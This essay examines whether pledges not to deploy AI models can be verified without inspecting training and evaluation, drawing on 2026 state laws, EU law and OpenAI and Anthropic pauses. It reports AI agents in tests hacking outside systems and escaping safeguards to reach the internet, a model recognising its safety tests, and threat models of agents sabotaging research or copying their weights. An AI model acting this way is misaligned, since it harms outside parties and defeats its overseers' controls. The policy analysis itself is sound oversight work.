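# Whether pledges not to deploy AI systems can be verified without covering training and evaluation

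## The stages of building an AI system and what verification means

A pledge not to deploy an AI system is a promise to keep a model out of use. A company can make one voluntarily, a legislature can impose one, and rival governments can exchange them by treaty. The pledge may leave the developer free to train and test the model, or it may limit training and testing too. Verification means giving people outside the organisation evidence to help them decide whether to believe the pledge. The open question is whether they can check a pledge that covers only deployment without also looking into training and testing.

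In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model fell short of the company's safety standards, The Irish Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company wants development to be safe internally too, but sets an extremely high bar for what it ships to users. OpenAI still hopes to reuse the base model to build later members of the GPT-6 family, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

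Suppose OpenAI had gone further and promised a regulator that nobody would use the model. An inspector could check that ChatGPT's menu does not offer GPT-6.1 Astra, but that would be weak evidence, because a dishonest developer could serve the model under another name, offer it privately to a few partners, or give it to its own engineers. Busy data centres would not reveal a violation either, since training and testing would keep the same machines busy. To verify the promise, the inspector would have to learn what the machines were doing and for whom.

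### From pre-training to release

A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is computation that changes the weights. Inference is running the model with the weights fixed to produce an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do inference.

The first stage, pre-training, uses an enormous body of text. At each step the software computes the model's prediction of the next fragment of text (a forward pass), measures the error, and works back through the model to find how each weight should change to reduce it (a backward pass). This produces a base model, which is fluent but hard to direct. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of demonstrations of the behaviour it wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without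 demonstrations, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Developers call everything after pre-training "post-training", and gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. The term "finished model" is therefore imprecise, because a developer can take a model it has promised not to deploy, train it for another month, and produce a model with different weights and a different name.

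Evaluation means running the model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for an earlier model in the same family, describes a test that gives the model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it oversteps its authorised scope. The predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers run such tests both during and after training.

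Internal use means using the model inside the organisation, for instance to write code or run experiments. This can feed directly back into development. InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that earlier models played a substantial role in training GPT-6 Astra. Release makes the model available to outsiders, often in steps. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying subscribers and software developers over the following days. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Which of these steps count as "deploying" a model is disputed.

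### Why the stages look alike from outside

The same kind of chip, the graphics processor or GPU, does all of this work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check one another's AI activities, Harack, Trager and colleagues explain that verification is difficult because computation is universal and fungible, meaning that any suitable machine can do any of these jobs. A satellite image may show roughly how big a data centre is, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers.

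Training and deployment share more than hardware, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe the training loop in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The system draws a batch of tasks and the current model makes several attempts at each, a phase that engineers call rollout. With 256 tasks and eight attempts at each, the model generates 2,048 answers before the software updates the weights. A checker then scores every attempt. In one common method, the software subtracts the task's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. If two attempts out of eight succeed, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the successes get about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. The software uses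 these values to update the weights, copies the new weights to the machines that generate answers, and repeats the loop.

Estimates of how much reinforcement learning time goes to rollout vary widely. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% of an average training step on a workload with ordinary answers and 58% on one with long chains of reasoning, and they cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. *BatchGen* (2026) gives 60–80% of training time. Longer answers raise the share, which explains much of the spread. Rollout's share of actual computation may be lower than its share of time, because most of the chips sit idle while the last few long answers finish. But scoring adds more inference when another model does the judging, as *SortedRL* (2026) notes. These figures don't apply to pre-training, which is nearly all forward and backward passes over fixed text.

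Engineers can run rollout and weight updates on separate groups of machines, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes, or run both at once on the same GPUs, as in *CTRL* (2026). Contact with the outside world does not distinguish deployment from training either. *ReFlow* points out that rollout may involve tools, simulators and external environments when developers train a model to act as an agent.

Evaluation is even closer to ordinary service, because a chip does the same kind of computation for a test question as for a customer's question. The tests in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used vLLM, a standard program for serving language models, to generate every answer. One year's problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, took under eight GPU-hours at 16 attempts per problem. The largest run, with 256 attempts per problem over four years of the competition, took about 1,012 GPU-hours.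 These experiments used modest open models, and a developer testing a leading model on long tasks will use far more computing time.

Gholipour and colleagues insist that rollout differs from ordinary serving, even though it runs on the same inference software, because its outputs become training data, the slowest answers determine its speed, and the inference software's probabilities must agree with the training software's. Methods of separating workloads could use these differences. The most important difference is whether the output goes into a weight update, a table of test scores or somebody's work, which is hard to determine from the chip.

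### Provers, verifiers and declarations

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It serves to detect and deter violations, and to let honest parties show that they are honest. Verification is only one part of an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes the technical mechanisms that establish whether anyone has broken the rules from the rules themselves and the institution that enforces them.

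The field has borrowed the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover must show that it kept a promise, and the verifier checks. Under a domestic law, the prover would be a company and the verifier a public agency. Between rival states, each government would be both, proving its own compliance while checking the other's. Harack and colleagues assume the prover will cheat wherever it expects to get away with it, which is sensible when designing checks even if most provers turn out to be honest.

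Checking usually starts from a declaration. The prover states which chips it owns and what they did, for example that a given cluster spent October on one training run and a set of evaluations. Such a statement can fail by being false, or by leaving something out. Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency accordingly ask whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, built on that division and arrived at four tasks for the verifier:

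- confirm that declared work happened as the prover described it;
- confirm that the declared work obeys the rules, since a prover might openly report something forbidden and hope that nobody notices;
- confirm that known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what the prover declared;
- confirm that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Checking declared work and detecting undeclared work require different tools. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the prover claims that a certain program produced a certain output from a certain input, and the verifier picks some of these claims and reruns the computation on its own hardware. A match supports the claim but doesn't show what other chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses undeclared work. The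 verifier records short codes that commit the prover to all the data entering and leaving a cluster without revealing it, and the prover must later show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. This method covers only clusters the verifier knows about, so finding hidden clusters requires other methods.

Baker and colleagues argue that a series of such checks is about as reliable as its weakest check, because a rational violator will cheat on the task where detection is least likely. If the verifier would catch a false entry 99 times in 100 but a hidden cluster only 30 times in 100, its chance of catching a careful violator is closer to 30%.

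Any check can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about a party that did nothing wrong. Making a test more sensitive reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. When cheating is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that ten of 1,000 monthly inspections are at sites that are breaking the rules, and that the test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. It would produce nine correct alarms and about fifty false ones. Baker and colleagues therefore expect an alarm to start an inquiry, with requests for clarification first, then a closer investigation, and penalties or a demand to switch off the chips only later. They also warn that methods based on sampling may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

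### Why a negative is harder to prove

A developer can support a claim that it ran safety tests by producing the test records, but no such record exists to show that it did not use a model. Even if every log it hands over is honest, the forbidden work could have happened on a chip or in a building that the logs do not cover. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof: a state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of many kinds. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, verifying a rule that only requires some work to take place involves the first of the four tasks. Verifying a rule that forbids something, as every pledge not to deploy does, also requires completeness.

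Inspectors base verification on declarations, which replace a vague denial with a limited number of specific statements, and they look separately for omissions using satellites, intelligence or informants. Because computing power is finite, they can also check how much of a known stock of chips the prover can account for with permitted work. The more the prover accounts for, the less remains for anything else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise describes accounting for computation as the way to prove that certain operations did not happen.

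How reassuring this is depends on what the pledge forbids. If a verifier can account for 95% of the time on a cluster of 10,000 chips, the remainder equals 500 chips running around the clock. That is far too few to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra, which used over 100,000 GPUs, but it could run an existing model for a research team all month. Harack and colleagues consider a similar case, a perfect system that covers 80% of the prover's hardware, and conclude that whether the rest matters depends on the political purpose of the agreement. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, and acknowledge that deployment may not need that scale to be dangerous. A ban on use therefore leaves the verifier less room for error than a ban on large training runs.

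### Three scopes of pledge

A release pledge is a promise not to make a model available to anyone outside the organisation that built it. Breaking it involves an outsider, such as a customer, a partner or someone who downloads the weights, and that person may reveal the breach. A mass release is public by nature, but a private arrangement with a few clients is much less visible.

An internal-use pledge is a promise not to put the model to work inside the organisation. Customers might never know of a breach, which would involve the developer's own staff running inference on its own chips. Permitted evaluations and reinforcement learning also run inference there. Baker and colleagues observe that checking public products would miss non-public uses such as cyberattacks or unsafe research. Either of these promises, or both together, is a deployment-only pledge if it sets no limit on training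 or evaluation.

A full-scope pledge also limits training runs and evaluations, or opens them to inspection. The prover must expose some of its most valuable secrets and the verifier has more to examine, but fewer unexamined activities remain that could conceal forbidden use.

A pledge that covers only deployment may be checkable. Baker and colleagues argue that a verifier concerned only with deployment need not confirm every detail of what the prover says about its other work. The verifier need only establish how much computation went to deployment and how much to everything else, and then examine the deployment part. They draw an analogy with a rule that covers only development, for which they suggest setting aside groups of chips that are impractical for training. The analogy is imperfect because reinforcement learning requires chips that can do inference, while serving customers does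 not require chips that can train.

The answer may therefore differ between pledges, and it also depends on whether "covering" training means limiting it or inspecting it. A developer that accepts no limit on its training might still have to open its training records, if nothing else can show that a busy cluster was not running AI systems for the developer's own staff.

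## What counts as deploying an AI system

Companies, legislators and researchers use the word "deploy" in at least four senses. Unless the parties to a pledge not to deploy a model agree on one in advance, a developer accused of breaking the pledge can choose a sense that excludes what it did.

### Four senses of the word

In one sense, deploying an AI system means releasing its weights openly, so that anyone can obtain a copy. Each holder can then run or retrain the model without permission, and the developer cannot recall the copies. This definition leaves out a great deal of use, since a developer can keep its weights secret and still serve hundreds of millions of people through a website.

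Customer access means that anyone who accepts the developer's general terms, usually a price and a usage policy, can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. This excludes private arrangements, and read literally it also excludes open release, because someone can download the weights without being a customer.

Partner access means that the developer lets selected outside organisations use the model, through an account or with a copy of the weights. The term does not cover the developer's own staff, and it is unclear whether it covers a parent company, a subsidiary or a contractor.

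Internal use is the hardest kind of deployment to define. A workable definition is that a person or automated process inside the organisation runs the model and uses its output for something other than training or evaluating that model. Having the model write a billing system would count as internal use, but giving it a mathematics test would not. Most of the difficult cases are those where use is hard to separate from training or evaluation.

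A release pledge rules out open release, customer access and partner access, but not internal use.

American lawmakers have mostly defined deployment in a way that matches the release pledge. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives a third party access "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Access does not count as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same definition. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) extends the exception to "researching" the model. All three laws define an affiliate in order to add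 up a corporate group's revenue, but none settles whether an affiliate is a third party.

### Cases at the boundary

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This partner access would have broken a promise to withhold the model from all outsiders, but not a promise to withhold it only from the general public. The state-law exception for evaluation would be hard to invoke, because the organisations had the model in order to find flaws in their own software. Still, their reports could help a developer improve its model, so the "primary purpose" of the access is open to argument. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report about a model before or at deployment, so a company that describes its partner programme as testing can delay the report.

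If a developer gives an agent a live internet connection only to evaluate it, and nobody outside the developer has access to the model, none of the four senses of deployment applies. Yet the agent can do everything to other people's computers that a deployed agent could. In the summer of 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests broke into outside organisations' systems. A definition based on purpose excludes such tests. They would count under a definition based on contact, in which a model is deployed whenever it can act on systems the developer does not control, but so would harmless tests of web browsing and much of the reinforcement learning that uses online tools.

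The state laws handle this case through incident reports, but not very well. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. Representative Obernolte's U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the injury requirement.

Reinforcement learning on real company work can train a model and produce useful work at the same time. Suppose that during training a model makes eight attempts to repair a fault in its developer's software, and an engineer installs the best one. The other seven serve only as training data, but the company gets its repair. A pledge that exempts runs whose *primary* purpose is training would probably exempt this run, but one that requires training to be the *sole* purpose would count it as internal use. If the software belonged to an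 outside company, the developer could present a commercial service as model development and claim the state-law exception.

The parties could avoid arguing about purposes by looking at where the outputs go. Training would remain exempt as long as only scores and updated weights left it. The developer would have to discard any working repairs the system produced during training, which is a real drawback, but both sides would know when a training run had turned into internal use.

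The last case is a model that writes its successor's code. A release pledge permits this without limit because no outsider has access, but an internal-use pledge forbids it because the output goes into a different model from the one that produced it. If the definition of deployment excludes such work, a developer can keep its pledge while using a model it pledged not to deploy to speed up everything it builds next, but including the work would forbid something leading developers already do.

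Training and internal use are harder to separate when the old model scores the new model's answers during reinforcement learning or writes its practice problems. This work trains the new model, but it is also internal use of the old one. A pledge about a named model should classify the work by what that model is doing. Otherwise, the developer could relabel almost any research assistance as training. If the "successor" is the same model after another month of fine-tuning, the developer can say that the model was helping to develop itself, so the pledge also needs a rule for when changed weights make a new model. SB 53 leaves the equivalent decision to developers, who set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures.

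### Internal use in state law

The three state laws exclude internal use from their definitions of "deploy" but regulate it explicitly in other clauses. Those duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

Each law requires such a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the developer's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the California version as a recognition that a model used only by employees can be dangerous. None of the laws defines "extensively" or "internal use".

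The developer must also send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The agencies keep the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from public-records requests. The California and New York laws differ on who controls the timetable, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's duty as matching California's.

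| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework covers internal use | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Departing from quarterly summaries | Developer sets another reasonable schedule | Agency must agree | Agency must agree |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

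The Illinois summaries have no separate start date, so they appear to be due when the act takes effect. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists that date as January 1, 2027, a year before developers need a framework.

None of this limits internal use, or even lists it. A developer can use an unreleased model throughout its offices if it follows its own framework, and the agency receives the developer's summary of its own risk assessment. These documents would not show an official whether engineers had used a particular model last month.

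Illinois is the only state that requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and must judge whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no copies. A company could write an internal-use pledge into its framework. An independent auditor would then check the pledge from 2028, and the duty to comply with the framework would make it legally binding. New York imposes civil penalties on developers that break their own frameworks, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

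Such a pledge would be easy to withdraw, though. All three laws let the developer change its framework and give it thirty days to publish the new version with a justification, so a company could drop the pledge weeks before telling the public.

The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version New York's legislature first passed, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others. It would have banned any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including internal use. It made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model", and for evaluating that model "or other frontier models". Using an existing model to test its successor would therefore not have counted as deployment, but using it to write the successor's code apparently would have.

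Neither the wider definition nor the ban lasted. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the replacement text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement removed use from the definition and added the confidential summaries. HB 3506, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, also counted use as deployment, but SB 315 follows California. The federal *FRONTIER Act* keeps the third-party definition but would require a framework to address the decision whether to "internally utilize" a model at all, not only whether to do so "extensively".

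### Europe's two triggers and the research exemption

Duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on two events. Placing on the market means making a system or general-purpose model available in the Union for the first time. Putting into service, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains, means the first use of a system for its intended purpose. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supply for the provider's own use, so a company can put a system into service without having any customers.

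Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and dangerous behaviour in AI systems, bases its reading of the Act on this. It argues that the Act can apply once a provider deploys a system, internally or externally, and also when people in the EU use the output of an internal system that runs abroad. For example, an American developer could come under the Act because its engineers in Dublin work with the output of an unreleased model in California.

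This reading is plausible for AI systems but less secure for general-purpose models, which are subject to the duties that matter most to leading developers. The Act's definition of such a model, which Springlex reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Developers and regulators could both cite Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, in support of their positions. It excuses a provider from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

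Article 2 contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A laboratory that built a model only for its own experiments might qualify, but a company that also meant to sell the model would not. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers any research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25, as published on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the same treatment to product-oriented research, which is most of what a commercial developer does.

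Lawyers had doubts about these provisions well before anyone had to apply them. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) listed the development phase, the Act's reach abroad and the limits of the research exemption as areas of uncertainty. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argued that the Act often does not account for how AI researchers work.

The 2026 test incidents turned these doubts into a dispute between the Commission and two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Commission officials were already in talks with both companies around the start of August, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission's AI Office sent them formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),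 which summarizes a Euronews report. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the companies' replies arrived on November 24. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January.

Some lawyers hold that the Act does not cover models still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offered a compromise: the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

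The official's position makes sense as policy, but the wording of Article 2(8) gives it little support. That exemption ends when a provider places the model on the market or puts it into service, and an escape is neither. The exception for real-world testing also fits poorly, because it describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, whereas this test was supposed to stay inside a simulation.

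The Commission has better arguments. The Article 2(8) exemption ends once a model is on sale, so it does not protect later tests on that model. According to KultureGeek's summary, Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks connected with development, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would not have to show that anyone deployed anything. It would still have to show that the Article 55 duties already applied to the models involved, and a developer could reply that the version under test was a new model that had never reached the market.

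If the official's reading prevails, a developer could come under the rules for marketed models by accident. If a pledge borrowed this definition, a developer could also break it by accident, through a leak from a test environment. Anyone checking the pledge would then need to know how well the developer contained its evaluations, even if the pledge never mentioned evaluation.

### Whether internal use should count

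METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out the basic case for regulating internal use in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). An AI agent used inside a company could sabotage later research, copy its own weights to outside machines, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. All of this could happen without a public release, and tests run shortly before release come too late to catch it. METR compares AI developers with researchers studying dangerous pathogens, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their results. It also objects to companies keeping models secret until release, because this exposes the public to risks people haven't heard of.

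*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, also argues that developers will use the most advanced future systems inside their own companies first, so a rule that begins at release will always take effect after the first serious use. If only release counts as deployment, a developer with a troubling model can avoid scrutiny by keeping it in-house, and still use it for research.

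METR's essay points out that the dangers of internal use could also arise while a developer is training or fine-tuning a model. Someone who counts internal use as deployment because harm can come before release therefore has the same reason to worry about training. The arguments about timing and incentives give a better reason to count internal use but not training, because they specifically concern the benefit a developer gets from putting a model to work.

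Critics can object that counting internal use as deployment leaves research undefined. The executive summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes internal deployment as "the deployment of AI systems within the companies developing them", which specifies where deployment happens but not which activities count. Almost everything people do with a model at an AI company could pass for research. A pledge that exempts research therefore allows the use that most worries METR and Apollo, in which models help to build more capable models, but a pledge that covers research may forbid the experiments that would show whether a model is safe. The European research exemption already has this problem, and *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that blurred boundaries between scientific and commercial aims create room for misuse.

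One reply is to separate research *on* a model from research *with* it. A scientist who examines a model's internal workings to learn why it deceives people is doing research on it, while one who asks it to design a faster chip is doing research with it. This distinction settles most ordinary cases, and the original New York bill made much the same one when it exempted development of the model itself. The distinction is unclear when a developer asks a model to find faults in its own training code. The developer is then doing research both on the model and with it, and the result may be a much more capable version of the model.

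A pledge could also limit how much a company uses the model internally. The word "extensively" in the state laws implies such a limit, and a pledge could replace it with a number, such as a monthly cap on computing time for all internal work with the model. A cap would stop a company from running thousands of copies as researchers while still allowing safety experiments. It would have to be low because inference needs so few chips.

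The objection holds for vague pledges, since a bare promise of "no internal use" would quickly lead to disputes. But that doesn't justify limiting a pledge to release, because the definition of release also has an undefined exception, for access whose primary purpose is evaluation or research, and lawmakers have accepted it. It would be more practical to forbid every use of the model except those on a written list, such as named capability tests and studies of its internal workings, with a computing budget for each. The drafters would also have to decide whether the list allows self-repair. A developer that wanted to do something new with the model would then have to ask first, and could not just call it research afterwards.

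## Pledges made in 2026 and the stages they cover

OpenAI and Anthropic announced ten restraints on their own work between August and November 2026, and more than half of them concern training. Few are pledges in the strict sense of a promise about future conduct. Some describe a pause that had already ended, and most of the others last until the company decides it is ready to continue. Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Anthropic withdrew an older promise about training.

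| Measure | Stage covered | Length | Who could check | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise not to train without assured safeguards (February) | Training | Withdrawn | Anyone who reads the policy | The new wording |
| OpenAI stops research runs that could execute code or reach the internet (reported August) | Evaluation and training | Varies by workload | OpenAI | The announcement |
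| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (reported August) | Training of models meant for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI | The announcement |
| OpenAI holds its largest reinforcement learning run (August) | One training run | Until it has more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | The announcement |
| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models (reported around September 1) | Training | Several weeks | Anthropic | The announcement |
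| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models (September) | Training | Until it trusts its new safeguards | OpenAI | The announcement |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Release | No end date | Customers, in part | No product with that name |
| White House Accord (September 29) | Controls on training and deployment, with no limit on either | Open-ended | An auditor each company picks | Whatever the company or auditor publishes |
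| Anthropic holds general release of new frontier models (November) | Customer access | Until its misuse filters improve | Customers, in part | Whether new models go on sale |
| Anthropic limits internal use of one model (November) | Internal use | Not stated | Evaluators inside the company | The announcement |
| Anthropic delays its next pre-training run (November) | Pre-training | At least six weeks, to January | Evaluators inside the company | The announcement and a stock-market filing |
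| Anthropic waits before using a new model for AI research (November) | Internal use for one purpose | 14 days per model | Evaluators inside the company | The announcement |

### Pauses in training

OpenAI acted first, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes several measures. Right after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one, and many of those involving its upcoming model, Astra, were still on hold in mid-August. This halt was the only measure either company announced in these months that restricted evaluation.

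OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment", and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In its policy newsletter, it stressed that it had not paused all research, training or customer-facing products.

As worded, the two-week pause left out pre-training and any model that OpenAI did not intend to deploy, so a run on an internal model could have continued. To verify the pause, an inspector would have had to distinguish reinforcement learning from evaluation on the same chips and find out which models OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI's own safety monitoring might have supplied some of the evidence. From August 7, the company required monitoring of all of Astra's tool use, and it estimated that such monitoring used computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference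 computing being monitored. But OpenAI named no outsider who had confirmed the pause, and said only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

The pause also did not commit OpenAI to anything about release. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI still released it.

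Anthropic disclosed a similar pause around September 1. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

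Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet without authorisation. Only OpenAI can judge whether it has met its condition for resuming. If a new model appeared some months later, customers would know that training had happened, but they could not work out when it had resumed.

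Anthropic's delay to pre-training looks firmer because it has a date. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to better protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. It also reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he called six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the delay would grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

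The delay covers one pre-training run, so Anthropic can go on improving its existing models through reinforcement learning.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The post does find one piece of independent support. In its share prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something. This is better evidence than exists for any of the other training pauses, and it comes from securities law, which was not designed for monitoring AI.

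The prospectus doesn't establish how long the delay was. With full access to Anthropic's clusters, an inspector could in principle confirm that no large pre-training run started before January. To confirm a six-week delay, the inspector would also need to know when the run would otherwise have started, and a company can invent a schedule afterwards. The company could easily solve this problem by lodging its schedule with an auditor in advance. For safety purposes, though, the January date probably matters more than the length of the delay.

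### Holds on release

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra applied to one named model. Beaumont described it as a delay, whereas The Irish Times wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release. The difference matters if the decision is treated as a pledge, because a delayed model may still come out. OpenAI's Saachi Jain explained that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The reported statements do not rule out using the model inside the company or releasing a retrained version.

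Anthropic's hold on releases is broader and vaguer. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, automated filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage but describes the six weeks as a delay to the release. The six weeks apply to pre-training, which is due to resume in January, and the hold on release has no fixed length.

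The word "general" leaves partner access open, so Anthropic could give a held model to selected organisations, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and still keep its pledge. It is also unclear which models count. A CNN report carried by Scripps News noted that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. Tech Trenches dates the latest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to November 9, three weeks before the essay. The hold may have begun after that, or Anthropic may not regard those models as new frontier models. Customers can see a launch as soon as it happens, but they can't tell whether it breaks the pledge until Anthropic says which models the pledge covers.

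### Limits on internal use

In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed "full internal deployment" of a frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring. This resembles an internal-use pledge, but "limiting" is no more precise than "extensively" in the state laws. It could mean access for 50 safety researchers or for half the engineers.

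The 14-day wait is more specific. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for two weeks in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company might lengthen the wait. Mathur adds that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt and may start once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. As reported, the rule also lets employees use the model for anything else that is not capabilities research.

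An inspector would need three definitions to apply the rule. The first is what "advances the frontier" means, since a developer could call a model a minor update. The second is when training ends, since a late round of fine-tuning might or might not restart the period the rule covers. The third is where safety research ends and capabilities research begins, which is likely to cause the most trouble. Anthropic says it is strengthening its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, to improve alignment, but better environments also tend to produce more capable models. If the new model spends its first fortnight repairing them, Anthropic could reasonably call the work exempt even though a critic would have grounds to call it a breach.

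Tech Trenches objects that the essay accepts that an evaluator could judge this line but does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. Independent evaluators such as METR might do this. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic has begun giving METR employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. But Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

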